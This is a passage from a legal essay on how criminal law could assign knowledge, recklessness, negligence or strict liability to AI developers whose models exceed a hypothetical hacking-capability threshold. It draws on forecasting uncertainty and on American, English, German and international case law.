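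A company that starts a training run intending to reach 75 has surely taken a substantial step, and if the model stalls at 60, the company did not choose to fail. Buying the chips is less clearly a substantial step, because the company could use them to train any model. Building the practice networks falls somewhere in between.

The authorities can bring a charge of attempt before the training run finishes if they can prove purpose. Under the Rome Statute, a person who completely and voluntarily gives up the criminal purpose is not liable for the attempt, so a company that had started such a run would still have a reason to stop it. Stopping because it ran out of money would not count as voluntary.

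### Practical certainty about a score that does not exist yet

Most developers would say they were not aiming at the forbidden capability, and the prosecution would then have to prove a mental state other than intent. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require knowledge, which suggests that AI's unpredictability arguably shields developers from liability under them.

The strength of that protection depends on which of the *Model Penal Code*'s two tests of knowledge applies. The code requires practical certainty for a result, but only awareness of a high probability for a fact that already exists. New Jersey's enacted version, in the *2020 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2020), makes the same distinction.

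A future score fits the stricter test better, because the high-probability rule concerns "the existence of a particular fact" and neither the model nor its score exists on 1 March. A prosecutor might reply that it is already a fact in March that this recipe, with this much compute, produces models above the line. On that view, it is enough for the company to be aware that this is highly probable.

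The argument has some merit for a recipe that gives the same result every time. But if chance during training can decide whether a model gains an ability, as the experiments with random seeds suggest, the recipe alone does not determine the model's score. Almost any future result can also be described as a tendency that already exists. For example, the farmer's dry stubble has a tendency to burn his neighbour's fence before he lights anything. If courts accepted such descriptions, the requirement of practical certainty would hardly ever apply.

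The Code does not define practical certainty as a percentage. The table shows how high a company's forecast would have to be if a court required 95% or 99% confidence that the model would reach 75. It assumes that forecast errors follow a bell curve and that the typical error is the standard deviation, so about two-thirds of results fall within one typical error of the forecast.

| Typical error in the forecast | Score needed for 95% confidence | Score needed for 99% confidence |
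|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 83 | 87 |
| 8 points | 88 | 94 |
| 13 points | 96 | Over 100, so impossible |

These figures are rough, partly because errors tend to shrink as scores approach 100. An error of five points is nearly the smallest a company could expect, because chance alone produces a typical error of about four points in a 100-network test, even when the forecaster knows the model's true success rate. With an error of 13 points, the top of the range found earlier for large increases in compute, hardly any forecast would be enough.

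A company whose best model so far scores 50 would therefore need to predict a very large jump precisely, and forecasts are least reliable for such jumps. Its managers would also have to believe the forecast, because knowledge is a state of mind. Under the Code, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the knowledge the crime requires. If an analyst predicts 90 and the managers honestly think the analyst has made an error, they do not know the model will cross the line, though they may well be reckless.

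### When a developer could know

A developer can be most certain when it repeats its own recipe. Suppose a company's last model scored 88, perhaps before the law came into force, and the company has since lost the only copy of the weights. It trains a replacement with the same data, settings and compute. If two such results typically differ by five points, the chance that the new model will score at least 75 is over 99%. Another company following a published recipe would be less certain, because small differences in data can change what a model learns.

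The answer is less clear when a company modestly enlarges a model that is already near the line. Suppose the line is a score of 75, the company's last model scored 73, and its forecast for a slightly larger one is 80, with a typical error of five points. The larger model then has about an 84% chance of crossing the line. A crossing is likely, and the company would have to justify going ahead, but it is hard to call an 84% chance a practical certainty. For that, the company would need a forecast in the high eighties or an existing model that was already over the line.

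Checkpoints can provide much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, the company's checkpoint scored 71 on 20 June, with three weeks of training left. The company then had good reason to worry, but whether it knew that the model would cross the line depends on how fast the score was rising. If the three previous weekly tests had given 70, 72 and 70, it could reasonably have expected the score to stay about the same. Scores of 50, 57 and 64 would point to a finished model well above 75, although progress often slows near the end of a run.

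If a second checkpoint scored 86 on 5 July, the model would have about a 99% chance of reaching 75 on the official test, even without improving in the last five days. Anyone who saw that result and then approved more training would find it very hard to deny knowledge. A score of 78 would be much weaker evidence. Because chance affects both tests, a model that scored 78 on the first would reach 75 on the second only about 70% of the time if it did not improve in between.

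The 5 July result might also change which test of knowledge applies. A checkpoint is a working model, and a statute could treat it as one. Its capabilities would then be an existing fact, so awareness of a high probability that it was over the line would be enough to establish the company's knowledge. A defence lawyer would argue that unfinished weights are not yet the model the law forbids, and a careful drafter would settle this in the definitions.

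A company that did not know on 1 March that its model would cross the line can therefore still be guilty of what it does in July, unless the offence is starting the run. If it stopped on 5 July and deleted the weights, it would have a good defence to a charge of knowingly making the model, because it took no step towards making it after it knew.

### The incentive not to look

A law that punishes only knowing offences can reward companies for taking less care. For example, two companies could train identical models, with only the first testing its checkpoints for hacking ability. If the first company sees a score of 86 and carries on, it is guilty of a knowing offence. If the second also carries on, it makes an equally dangerous model, but without a score it may not have the knowledge the offence requires.

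The incentive is limited because large runs are so expensive that developers want forecasts of loss for their own purposes, and customers want to know how well a model writes software. But a company can meet both needs without ever testing how well the model attacks networks.

Lawyers' usual answer is the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact much like someone who knows it. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

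In that case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It had chosen a fryer made for sale outside the United States, which carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion, and Pentalpha began selling fryers to an American company. Eight of the nine justices agreed that a jury could find that Pentalpha knew of the patent. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge.

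*Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the US Supreme Court took the doctrine from criminal law, where federal courts had long accepted it. An AI company that believes its model can probably take over networks could act much as Pentalpha did. It might hire an outside tester but conceal that it trained the model on thousands of attacks, and it might withhold the tools the model needs to do well. The tester's reassuring report would not protect the company, just as the lawyer's opinion did not protect Pentalpha.

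However, avoiding a test is wilful blindness only if the company already believes the capability is probable. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Global-Tech*, the court rejected a looser standard that would have covered a defendant who knew there was a chance and paid no attention to it. A company is therefore not wilfully blind if it has never considered how well its model hacks, or if it thinks there is a 20% chance that the model will cross the line and chooses not to test it.

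The second requirement can also be hard to prove. Cancelling a scheduled test, or telling staff not to write down a score, is plainly a deliberate action. Never planning a test is more ambiguous, because a small company may lack the staff to run one. Prosecutors have less to prove under the *Model Penal Code*, because its high-probability rule does not require any act of avoidance.

Both versions concern facts that exist, so they apply much better to a checkpoint than to a forecast. Before training, the only existing facts a company can avoid learning are things like its small models' scores. Suppose it skips those tests because it suspects the results would be alarming, and the results would have produced the forecast of 80 described above. That forecast would have shown the company an 84% chance that the model would cross the line, which probably falls short of practical certainty. It makes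 little sense to treat the company as knowing more because it avoided the forecast than it would have known from reading it.

The doctrine of wilful blindness removes much of a developer's incentive to avoid testing once its staff suspect, late in a training run, that the model has crossed the line. It does little about a developer that arranges its work so that nobody becomes suspicious. A legislature could cover that case by requiring tests at fixed points in training and making it an offence to skip them.

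### Whose knowledge counts in a company

A company has no mind of its own, so what it knows depends on whose knowledge the law attributes to it. The American rule is broad. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that a corporation is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their employment and for its benefit. If an engineer reads the score of 86 on 5 July and restarts the run after a hardware failure, her employer can be guilty of knowingly making the model, even if no manager knows the result.

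The English rule depends more on seniority. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The section came into force on 29 June 2026 and applies to companies of all sizes, as Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains. The rule previously covered only certain economic crimes. A briefing published by Mondaq adds that prosecutors don't have to show that the organisation authorised or knew of the conduct, and that the older common-law route to liability still exists.

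Under section 250, the engineer's knowledge would not be enough unless she counted as a senior manager. Osborne Clarke describes the test as one of actual influence over decisions rather than job title. A research lead who can decide whether a billion-dollar run continues might well qualify, even with several layers of management above her. Having reasonable procedures would not give the company a defence, as Hargreaves (2026) notes in *Section 250*.

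But section 250 only passes a senior manager's guilt on to the company, and it does not treat the manager as knowing something they did not know. This matters in a large laboratory because one team may test the model while another runs the training. If the engineer only files the result, and a research director approves the final week of training without seeing it, no single person both knew the result and approved the training.

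Some lawyers would solve this with collective knowledge, which adds together what different employees know and treats the total as the company's knowledge. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by keeping its testers and decision-makers apart. The objection is that nobody in the company had a guilty mind. The company failed to pass on information, which looks more like negligence than knowledge, and calling it knowledge would punish poor organisation as though it were a deliberate choice. The objection seems right where a test result accidentally never reached the decision-makers. It is much weaker where managers set up the separation to avoid hearing bad news, but wilful blindness may already apply to those managers.

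Another approach, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis and described by Slabe, is for courts to infer a company's state of mind from patterns of injurious conduct instead of from its employees' thoughts. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be difficult to prove. This would be even harder for a training offence, because a single training run is not a pattern and a model that is kept locked away has not injured anyone.

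### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

A treaty against dangerous AI might borrow its mental element from international criminal law. Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the default for crimes that the ICC tries, such as genocide and war crimes, and requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge of a consequence requires that same awareness.

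Judges disagreed at first about how much certainty this required. Badar (2009) recounts in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* that a pre-trial chamber in Lubanga's case read Article 30 as including *dolus eventualis* in January 2007. This concept from continental European law roughly covers a person who foresees that a result may follow and accepts it. The chamber did not rely on it in its next major decision, in September 2008.

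In the 2014 appeal judgment, the ICC judges took a much stricter view. They noted that Article 30 uses the word "will" rather than "may" or "could", and they set the standard at "virtual certainty" because nobody can be absolutely certain about the future. They also criticised the trial judges for describing the test in terms of risk, but found that this had not changed the result. Some scholars have favoured a wider reading. Badar reports Kai Ambos's view that Article 30 might include versions of *dolus eventualis* that require awareness or certainty about the consequence, but even those might not cover a developer who saw only a moderate risk.

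Lubanga's case shows what kind of evidence can meet this standard. He and others had agreed to build an army that could control Ituri, a region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That aim was not in itself a crime under the Statute. But the judges held that carrying out the plan was virtually certain to lead to recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting, which is a crime. The group was already coordinating such recruitment before the period covered by the charges, so its members had ample experience of what their methods produced.

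A plan to build the world's most capable model resembles the plan to build an army, because its goal may be lawful even if one of its consequences is not. But a developer that has never crossed the line has no comparable experience, and its forecast would have to meet roughly the same standard as under the *Model Penal Code*. Article 30 would require more than the Code does for finished models and checkpoints, because it requires awareness that a circumstance exists and has no rule that awareness of a high probability is enough.

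A treaty offence modelled on Article 30 would therefore cover developers who meant to build the forbidden capability, and a few who repeated a proven recipe or ignored a decisive checkpoint. It would rarely cover developers whose models turned out more capable than expected. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", so the treaty's drafters could set a lower standard if they wrote it into the offence.

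## Could a developer be reckless or negligent about crossing the line?

A developer is reckless about crossing a capability line if it knows there is a substantial chance that its model will cross it and trains the model anyway without a good enough reason. Prosecutors should find recklessness easier to prove than knowledge, which requires practical certainty. A developer who never noticed the chance may still be negligent if a reasonable developer would have noticed it. Poor forecasting makes knowledge harder to prove but can make recklessness easier to prove, because a company that knows its forecasts can miss by 20 points also knows that a model forecast to score 60 might score 80.

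### The parts of the recklessness test

To prove the invented offence, a prosecutor must show at least recklessness. This means that the developer was aware of a substantial risk, took it without justification, and deviated grossly from how a law-abiding person would act. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the risk must be that an element of the offence "exists or will result from his conduct". Those words clearly cover a future score, so the prosecutor doesn't have to argue that the score was already a fact on 1 March.

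A conviction can depend on whether the defendant was aware of a risk, as in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and they frightened her. Colorado convicted him under a test that required only that a reasonable person would take the messages as threats. The US Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection of free speech required the state to show at least that he was aware others could regard the messages as threatening violence, and that he sent them anyway. A developer who never considered how well its model might attack networks lacks that kind of awareness, even if the danger was obvious to everyone else.

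English law also requires awareness of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic bin. They expected the fire to go out, but it spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions and abandoned an earlier rule that a person could be reckless without noticing a risk if it would have been obvious to a reasonable person. Under the new test, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to them, to take it. The test does not require a "substantial" risk or a "gross" deviation, so an English prosecutor could rely on a smaller chance of crossing the line than an American prosecutor could.

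Proving awareness can be difficult. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (Rapp, 2008), a work on civil law, cites economic research suggesting that people do not process risk as the legal definition assumes, and that decisions are hard to classify as conscious or unconscious. A large training run probably leaves better evidence than most decisions, because staff write forecasts and managers approve budgets.

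A risk can be substantial without coming close to being likely, according to the lead opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a case about whether reckless assaults count as violent felonies for sentencing. Someone who speeds through a crowded street may be reckless even if they will probably hit nobody. If someone points a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a friend and pulls the trigger for fun, the chance of it firing is about 17%, and few jurors would hesitate to call that reckless.

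The law has not settled how small a chance can be and still count as "substantial." In *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, Simons asks whether "substantial" and "unjustifiable" are separate requirements or depend on each other. If they are separate, a 1% chance of crossing the line might be too small to count, however bad the company's reasons. If they depend on each other, a small chance could be enough when the danger is grave and the reason for taking it is trivial.

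Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan would drop the requirement that a risk be of a certain size. In their book *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they ask only whether a person's reasons justified the risks they believed they were taking. Simons, reviewing the book in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, objects that this would criminalize a man who walks through a crowd sadistically hoping that someone will bump into him and get hurt, however unlikely that is. A training offence seems to need some minimum level of risk, because almost any large training run has a tiny chance of producing a forbidden result.

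No statute fixes the minimum as a percentage. Simons mentions that Ohio's code referred to a known risk that a result is "likely", but this apparently meant only that there was good reason to expect the result. The legal scholar Paul Robinson argues more broadly that offences modelled on the Model Penal Code set out when a jury should blame someone for disregarding a risk, but do not specify beforehand which risks the law prohibits. The invented offence partly avoids this problem by naming a test and a score, but a company still could not tell from it whether it may start a training run with a 7% chance of reaching that score.

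### How the same error affects two forecasts

Suppose the line is a score of 75, and one company forecasts that its model will score 60 while another forecasts 90 for its own. The table shows each model's chance of reaching the line for three sizes of standard error, which is the typical size of a forecasting mistake.

| Forecast | Standard error of 5 | Standard error of 10 | Standard error of 20 |
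|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% | 7% | 23% |
| 90 | 99.9% | 93% | 77% |

The company that forecasts 90 with an error of 5 is practically certain to cross the line, so it knows it will. With an error of 20, it has a good defence to a charge of knowledge, because the model has about a one-in-four chance of staying below 75. That defence hardly helps against a charge of recklessness, since a 77% risk is substantial on any view. The company that forecasts 60 has almost no chance of crossing the line if its forecasts are precise, but if they are poor, it takes a greater risk than the man with the revolver. As the error grows, both companies' chances of crossing move towards 50%, which is too low for knowledge but high enough for recklessness.

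The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that forecasts are not too high or too low on average, and that the company knows its standard error. None of these is quite true. If a company forecasts 90 with an error of 20, the bell curve implies a 31% chance that its model will score over 100, which is impossible. Forecasts of AI progress have also tended to be too low. If a company's past forecasts were five points low on average, it should treat a forecast of 60 as 65, and with an error of 10 its chance of crossing the line rises from 7% to 16%. And if random variation in training produces either a low score or a high one, with little in between, a bell curve won't describe the risk.

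In the earlier example, the company that forecast 55 on 1 March had a 2% chance of crossing the line if its standard error was 10, and a 16% chance if it was 20, so the case against it on that date is doubtful. By 20 June it had a checkpoint scoring 71. If its staff then expected a final score of 73, with a standard error of 6, the chance of crossing was 37%. Anyone who knew this and approved the last three weeks of training consciously ran a substantial risk, even though they could reasonably expect the model to stay below the line.

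All this assumes that the managers see the margin of error as well as the forecast. If an analyst reports "60" and nothing else, a manager may honestly believe that the model will stay well below 75. The law then gives the company a reason to leave out the margin of error, which is the most useful part of the forecast. A prosecutor could answer this defense by showing that the manager had seen earlier forecasts miss by 20 points.

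Criminal law also judges each run separately. A company that starts ten independent runs, each with a 7% chance of crossing the line, has about an even chance of crossing it at least once, but a jury might not consider any single run reckless.

Jurors may not apply these distinctions precisely. Verdict's *Why Can't Jurors Distinguish Knowing From Reckless Misconduct* (2012) discusses a study that found jurors had difficulty telling knowledge from recklessness. A jury might therefore convict a company of knowingly crossing the line when the chance of crossing was 77% or 93%, although neither figure is a practical certainty.

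### Accepting the result in German law

German law has no exact equivalent of recklessness. It divides conscious risk-taking between conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) and conscious negligence. People act with conditional intent if they recognise that a result is possible and accept it, or at least resign themselves to it for the sake of what they want. If they recognise the risk but seriously trust, rather than vaguely hope, that the result will not happen, they are only negligent. The difference matters because, under section 15 of the German Criminal Code, an offence covers only intentional conduct unless the statute expressly punishes negligence.

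A German version of the invented offence that named no mental state would therefore require at least conditional intent. Two companies with the same 23% chance of crossing the line could have committed different wrongs, or one could have committed none. Suppose the first plans to stop training if a checkpoint reaches 70, pays for weekly tests, and has stopped runs before. It can plausibly claim it trusted the model to stay below 75. The second has no such plan, and its research director writes that if the model crosses the line, "the lawyers can deal with it". A court could easily conclude that the second company had accepted the result. Under the *Model Penal Code* both might be reckless, although the first would have a much better argument that the risk was justified.

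A German case shows that the timing of acceptance also matters. In 2016 two men raced their cars down a Berlin shopping street at about 160 kilometres an hour, running several red lights, and one of them hit and killed a driver who had the right of way. A Berlin court convicted both of murder. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the convictions in 2018 because, on the trial court's findings, the men had recognised and accepted the danger to life only as they entered the junction, when they could no longer avoid the crash. A second trial court found that the intent had formed earlier, and in 2020 the Federal Court upheld the murder conviction of the driver who had hit the victim.

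A company that first accepts on the last day of training that its model may cross the line would have a similar defence, if it has no decisions left to make. One that accepts this on 20 June would not, because it can still change or stop the run. The Berlin drivers could also argue that they had not accepted a crash, because it might have killed them too. A developer has no comparable reason to want a low score, since the model that crosses the line is probably the one customers will pay most for. But commercial motive is weak evidence on its own, because every developer has it.

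### Whether unpredictability is itself the risk

*If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) argues that the makers of robots that learn from experience cannot escape blame just because the robots are unpredictable. A developer might offer a similar defense for a capability that nobody could predict. The paper accepts that the makers of a self-driving car cannot foresee everything it will do, but argues that "the robots' very unpredictability" creates duties of care. It compares the makers to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. If the tiger kills people in the street, he cannot excuse himself by saying that tigers are wild and nobody can control them. Gless and colleagues also worry that if neither the robot nor its maker can be liable, nobody will answer for the death of a random victim.

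Their argument can be adapted to a training run. A company that spends a billion dollars to make a model more capable, by a method whose results it can't predict, has chosen to give up control over how capable the model will be. It knows this when it starts, and may have said so in its own research papers. It would be strange if the company could avoid liability by choosing a method so unpredictable that no particular outcome was likely. On this view, the company is culpable for knowingly starting a process that could produce almost anything.

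Civil law offers some support. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) argues that a developer would probably still be responsible for releasing "a volatile system without proper controls", even if the model's behaviour were too unpredictable for the developer to foresee the specific harm. Exactly how someone gets hurt does not matter if the developer should have foreseen the general kind of harm.

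However, these arguments concern negligence involving released systems that have injured someone, and Choi's concerns compensation rather than punishment. The tiger is also an imperfect comparison, because everyone knows that a hungry tiger is dangerous. A developer before training is more like someone incubating an egg without knowing the species. The keeper has a fair idea of the danger if the last three eggs from the same nest hatched into crocodiles, but can't tell what will come out of a kind of egg that nobody has hatched before.

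Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless only if they disregard a risk that the element of the offence will result. For the invented offence, that is the risk that the model will take control of 75 of 100 networks. A chief executive who tells a newspaper that AI may one day endanger humanity has not shown awareness of that risk. If general unease were enough, every developer who took AI safety seriously would be reckless about every capability a legislature might list, including hacking, weapons design and fraud, while a colleague who had never thought about safety would be innocent.

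The accused need not have thought of the number 75, since ignorance of the law is rarely a defence. It should be enough that they were aware the model might be able to take over most networks of the kind in the test. The difficult cases lie between that awareness and general unease. Ferzan's *Opaque Recklessness* (2001) describes such cases, in which people knowingly do something dangerous but fail to think through what makes it dangerous. They may escape liability because they are not aware of the specific risk, or courts may wrongly treat them as fully reckless.

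In a hypothetical example, three research directors each approve a run that has a 23% chance of crossing the line. Ana has read the figure. Ben has not read it, but he has sat through months of briefings on how quickly the company's models are improving at network attacks. He thinks of the run as "dangerous" and never considers in what way. If someone asked him whether the model might be able to take over most of the practice networks, he would immediately answer yes. Carla works on a different kind of model and has only a general feeling, mostly from the news, that AI is risky. She would not know how to answer the same question.

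Ana is aware of the risk, but Carla is only uneasy about harm, and treating that unease as awareness of this particular harm would be the kind of substitution Ferzan rejects. In the article's example, a court would count a person's awareness that they might cause some harm as awareness that they might cause death. Ferzan argues that this misdescribes how mental states work. Another solution would be to look for an earlier moment when the person chose not to think about the risk. Ferzan doubts this too, because people may not be able to decide to be unaware of something, and the earlier choice may have been just as unreflective.

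Ben is the opaquely reckless one. Ferzan proposes a new mental state for people like him, which combines a conscious decision to do something dangerous with a "preconscious" appreciation of the exact risk. Simons raises the possibility that awareness might include knowledge a person could call up with a moment's thought. Neither idea is part of the *Model Penal Code*'s definition. In practice, a prosecutor would show the jury the briefings and ask them to infer that Ben was aware of the risk, and many juries probably would.

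Unpredictability is therefore part of a culpable risk only when the developer knows that the forbidden result is possible. A developer with a forecast of 60 and a standard error of 20 knows this, and so does Ben, if the jury accepts that he understood his experience. Saying "we never know what these models will do" doesn't show that knowledge, although a careful developer who believes it should find out more.

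### Reasons for taking the risk

A person can knowingly take a large risk without being reckless. A surgeon may perform an operation that is the patient's only chance of survival, even if it will probably kill the patient. A developer would also claim good reasons for taking a risk, such as finding new medicines or helping hospitals repair weaknesses in their networks. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the jury must consider the nature and purpose of the conduct, so benefits to other people count.

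Legal scholars have defended this kind of weighing in civil law. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to stricter forms of civil liability partly because negligence accounts for the benefits of AI models to people outside the company. Stricter rules might lead developers to withhold useful abilities. Gless and colleagues suggest that the standard of care should depend on a robot's social value, so makers of robot toys should get less latitude than makers of self-driving cars that reduce accidents.

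But only the benefits that depend on taking this particular risk should count. If the company could get nearly the same medical benefits from a smaller run, or from one that left out training on computer security, then risking crossing the line added very little. The company that wants to repair hospital networks has a stronger case, because the skill that helps find weaknesses in them is the one the law forbids. A prosecutor would reply that the legislature banned such models despite their benefits. That reply works against a company that deliberately crosses the line, but it is weaker against one that runs a 7% chance of doing so, because a ban on crossing does not specify how small the chance must be for a useful run to be acceptable.

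Jurors would have little guidance in weighing such things. Simons makes this complaint about the jury instruction that Alexander and Ferzan propose, which tells jurors to weigh a person's reasons against the perceived risk without explaining which reasons justify a risk. A jury comparing the value of future medicines with a 23% chance of a forbidden test score would be making a judgement about technology policy, and two juries could easily disagree.

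Precautions also affect whether taking the risk is justified, some more than others. Suppose a company forecasts a score of 60 with an error of 10, tests a checkpoint every week, and will stop training if the score reaches 70. If this would prevent nine out of ten crossings, the chance of finishing a model above the line falls from 7% to 0.7%. Locked computers and guarded weights reduce the chance that someone will use or steal a forbidden model, but the chance of finishing one stays at 7%.

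The defence could reply that the law forbids the model only because of what it might do, so a company that makes misuse very unlikely has removed most of the reason to blame it. This is a fair argument about how much punishment the company deserves, but a less convincing one that it wasn't reckless, because the legislature chose to forbid making the model, whether or not anybody uses it. A company that relied only on safeguards against misuse would in effect be treating the offence as one of allowing misuse.

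A developer may also argue that competitors are running the same risk. Suppose five companies each have an independent 7% chance of crossing the line. The chance that at least one does is 30%, and it falls only to 25% if the most careful company withdraws. If that company's presence makes the others more careful, or its model helps defend against theirs, withdrawing might make the world more dangerous.

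This is a poor defence, though it might persuade a government deciding how to regulate the industry. The five-point difference is almost all the risk that the company itself creates. If each of the five companies could rely on the other four, all of them would be justified and the law would restrain nobody. The standard in the *Model Penal Code* is the conduct of a law-abiding person, and a law-abiding driver does not join a street race just because it would happen without them. Competition might still matter at sentencing, or if a company can show that it took unusual steps to reduce the danger.

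### What a reasonable developer would forecast

A company that is unaware of a risk can still be negligent if its failure to notice the risk was a gross deviation from reasonable care. The legislature would have to write this lower standard into the invented offence.

A reasonable developer would presumably use the forecasting methods that similar developers know. It would train small models with the planned recipe, measure their partial success at network attacks, and report a margin of error. It would also test checkpoints, and repeat the forecast if engineers changed the recipe. Scaling laws have been familiar for years, so a large company that made no forecast would have little excuse. Choi argues that civil law would expect an AI developer to know the field's common techniques, but not to use cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice. By that standard, a company that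 started a training run soon after the first paper on hinted scaling laws appeared in 2026 would hardly have been negligent for not using them.

Smaller developers might ask for a lower standard. In Choi's account of civil law, an unpaid hobbyist has to know what a reasonable AI modeller would know, just as a newly licensed teenager has to drive as well as everyone else. The *Model Penal Code* refers to a reasonable person "in the actor's situation", and Simons criticises it for not explaining which features of the situation count. A court might take into account that a company could afford to train only three small models, or it might decide that a company that can't afford to forecast shouldn't train the large model.

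A developer that makes no forecast is negligent about crossing the line only if a proper forecast would have revealed the risk. Suppose a company makes no forecast and its model scores 78. If experts later agree that the best available methods would have given a forecast of 60 with an error of 5, a careful company would have seen a 0.1% chance of crossing the line and gone ahead too. If the error would have been 20, a careful company would have seen a 23% chance. Large errors therefore help to prove negligence for the same reason they help to prove recklessness. Gless and colleagues illustrate the limit of negligence with someone who touches a wire that is invisibly connected to a bomb. She causes the explosion, but she could not have discovered the danger however careful she was.

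Jurors would have to reconstruct the forecast after learning that the model had crossed the line, and a result often looks predictable once it has happened. A defendant would want to show them its forecasts for other training runs, especially runs that turned out as expected.

The most difficult issue is whether a company can defend itself by showing that it did what all its competitors did. In civil law it usually cannot. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. With working radio receivers, the crews could have heard the weather forecast, but most tugs did not carry them. The court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

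Choi nevertheless thinks a standard based on custom may suit AI better. American courts already judge doctors and lawyers largely by the accepted practices of their profession, and a doctor who follows a respectable minority school has taken due care even if most colleagues disagree. AI methods are changing quickly, and courts may find it hard to identify one reasonable way to forecast. A standard based on custom would allow different approaches but still rule out obviously unacceptable practices.

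Letting industry custom set the standard of care has some appeal for forecasting methods, on which researchers disagree in good faith. It is riskier for deciding whether a company should forecast at all, because a handful of companies lead the field and all of them want to move quickly. Under that rule, if none of them tested small models for hacking ability, none would be negligent. A criminal court could take a middle position in which custom would not settle the matter, but a prosecutor would usually struggle to show that a company had grossly departed from reasonable care by doing what nearly every expert in the field did.

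This civil-law work applies only partly to crime. Choi points out that a civil negligence claim requires an actual injury and proof that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the invented offence needs no victim, so a careless developer could commit it without owing anyone compensation.

### Punishing a failure to notice

A negligence offence would remove one advantage of not forecasting a model's capabilities, because the missing forecast would become part of the case against the company. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that whether anyone can foresee harm from AI depends largely on how diligent its creators are, and that they currently have little incentive to be diligent. The paper deals mainly with civil liability and regulation, and recommends judging each party by how responsibly it acted given what it knew about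 the system.

The incentive would remain, however. Ramakrishnan expects civil liability, including negligence, to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to make sure developers do both. A criminal penalty could make this worse. A company that carefully documents a 7% risk gives prosecutors their best evidence, while one that does a superficial forecast and finds nothing can at least claim it tried.

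Scholars also dispute whether anyone should be punished for taking a risk they did not notice. Alexander and Ferzan argue that no one should, because criminal blame is for choosing to take an unjustified risk, and someone who does not see the risk has made no such choice. Simons thinks people can deserve blame for paying no attention to a risk that would be obvious to most others. He accepts that it would be unfair to punish those who are completely incapable of following the law, for example because of insanity.

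The objection to punishing inadvertence is strongest for a momentary lapse, such as a tired driver who misses a red light. Planning a large training run takes months and involves many people, so a company has many chances to ask how dangerous the model might become. A company that never asks is more like a builder who puts up a tower without testing the ground than like the driver. But this is mainly an argument for punishing companies. An individual engineer may have reasonably assumed that another team was doing the forecast, and the *Model Penal Code*'s requirement of a gross deviation should protect her.

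Legislatures tend to reserve criminal negligence for conduct that kills or seriously injures someone. Applying it to a developer because of a model's test score would extend it considerably, and a long prison sentence would be hard to defend. A fine on the company would be easier to justify, particularly if the law already specified what forecasting developers had to do.

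## Could the law punish crossing the line without proof of foresight?

A legislature could make a developer liable for crossing a capability line even if the developer did not foresee it. Courts would probably accept such an offence if its wording were clear and the penalty were a fine. A prison sentence of several years would be much harder to defend. American courts presume that serious crimes have a mental element unless the legislature has plainly removed it, and without one a careful developer could go to prison for an unlucky result.

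### Rats in a warehouse

Courts accept strict liability mainly for public-welfare offences, which cover products such as food and medicines that can injure many people who have no way of checking them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case against the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse. Park worked in Philadelphia and had left sanitation to subordinates, although the Food and Drug Administration had written to him the year before about similar conditions in another warehouse. A jury convicted him, and he was fined $50 on each of five counts.

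The Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park knew about the rodents, only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem and that he failed to do so. The Court said his duty required "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance". Under this kind of strict liability, a defendant must still exercise foresight, but the prosecutor need not prove what the defendant actually foresaw. Such liability would therefore cover a research director who had authority over a training run but never saw her testers' results.

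The Court also held that the law does not require what is "objectively impossible", so a defendant can offer evidence that it was powerless to prevent the violation. The prosecution must then prove that the defendant could have prevented it. A developer might argue that no available forecast could have shown that its model would score 78. The prosecutor would reply that the company could have decided not to train it. By that reasoning nobody would ever be powerless, since Acme could also have kept rodents away from its food by closing the warehouse. A better test would be whether the company could have stayed below the line while still carrying out a lawful training run. A company that tested its checkpoints every week and stopped training at a score of 70 would have a much stronger defence than one that tested nothing.

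### The converted rifle

The main obstacle to a strict offence with a long sentence is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police found a rifle in Staples's home, of a type that normally fires one shot per trigger pull. Someone had modified it to fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law, and Staples had not registered it. He testified that it had never fired automatically while he owned it. The trial judge told the jury that the prosecution did not have to prove he knew it could, and the jury convicted him of an offence that carried up to ten years in prison.

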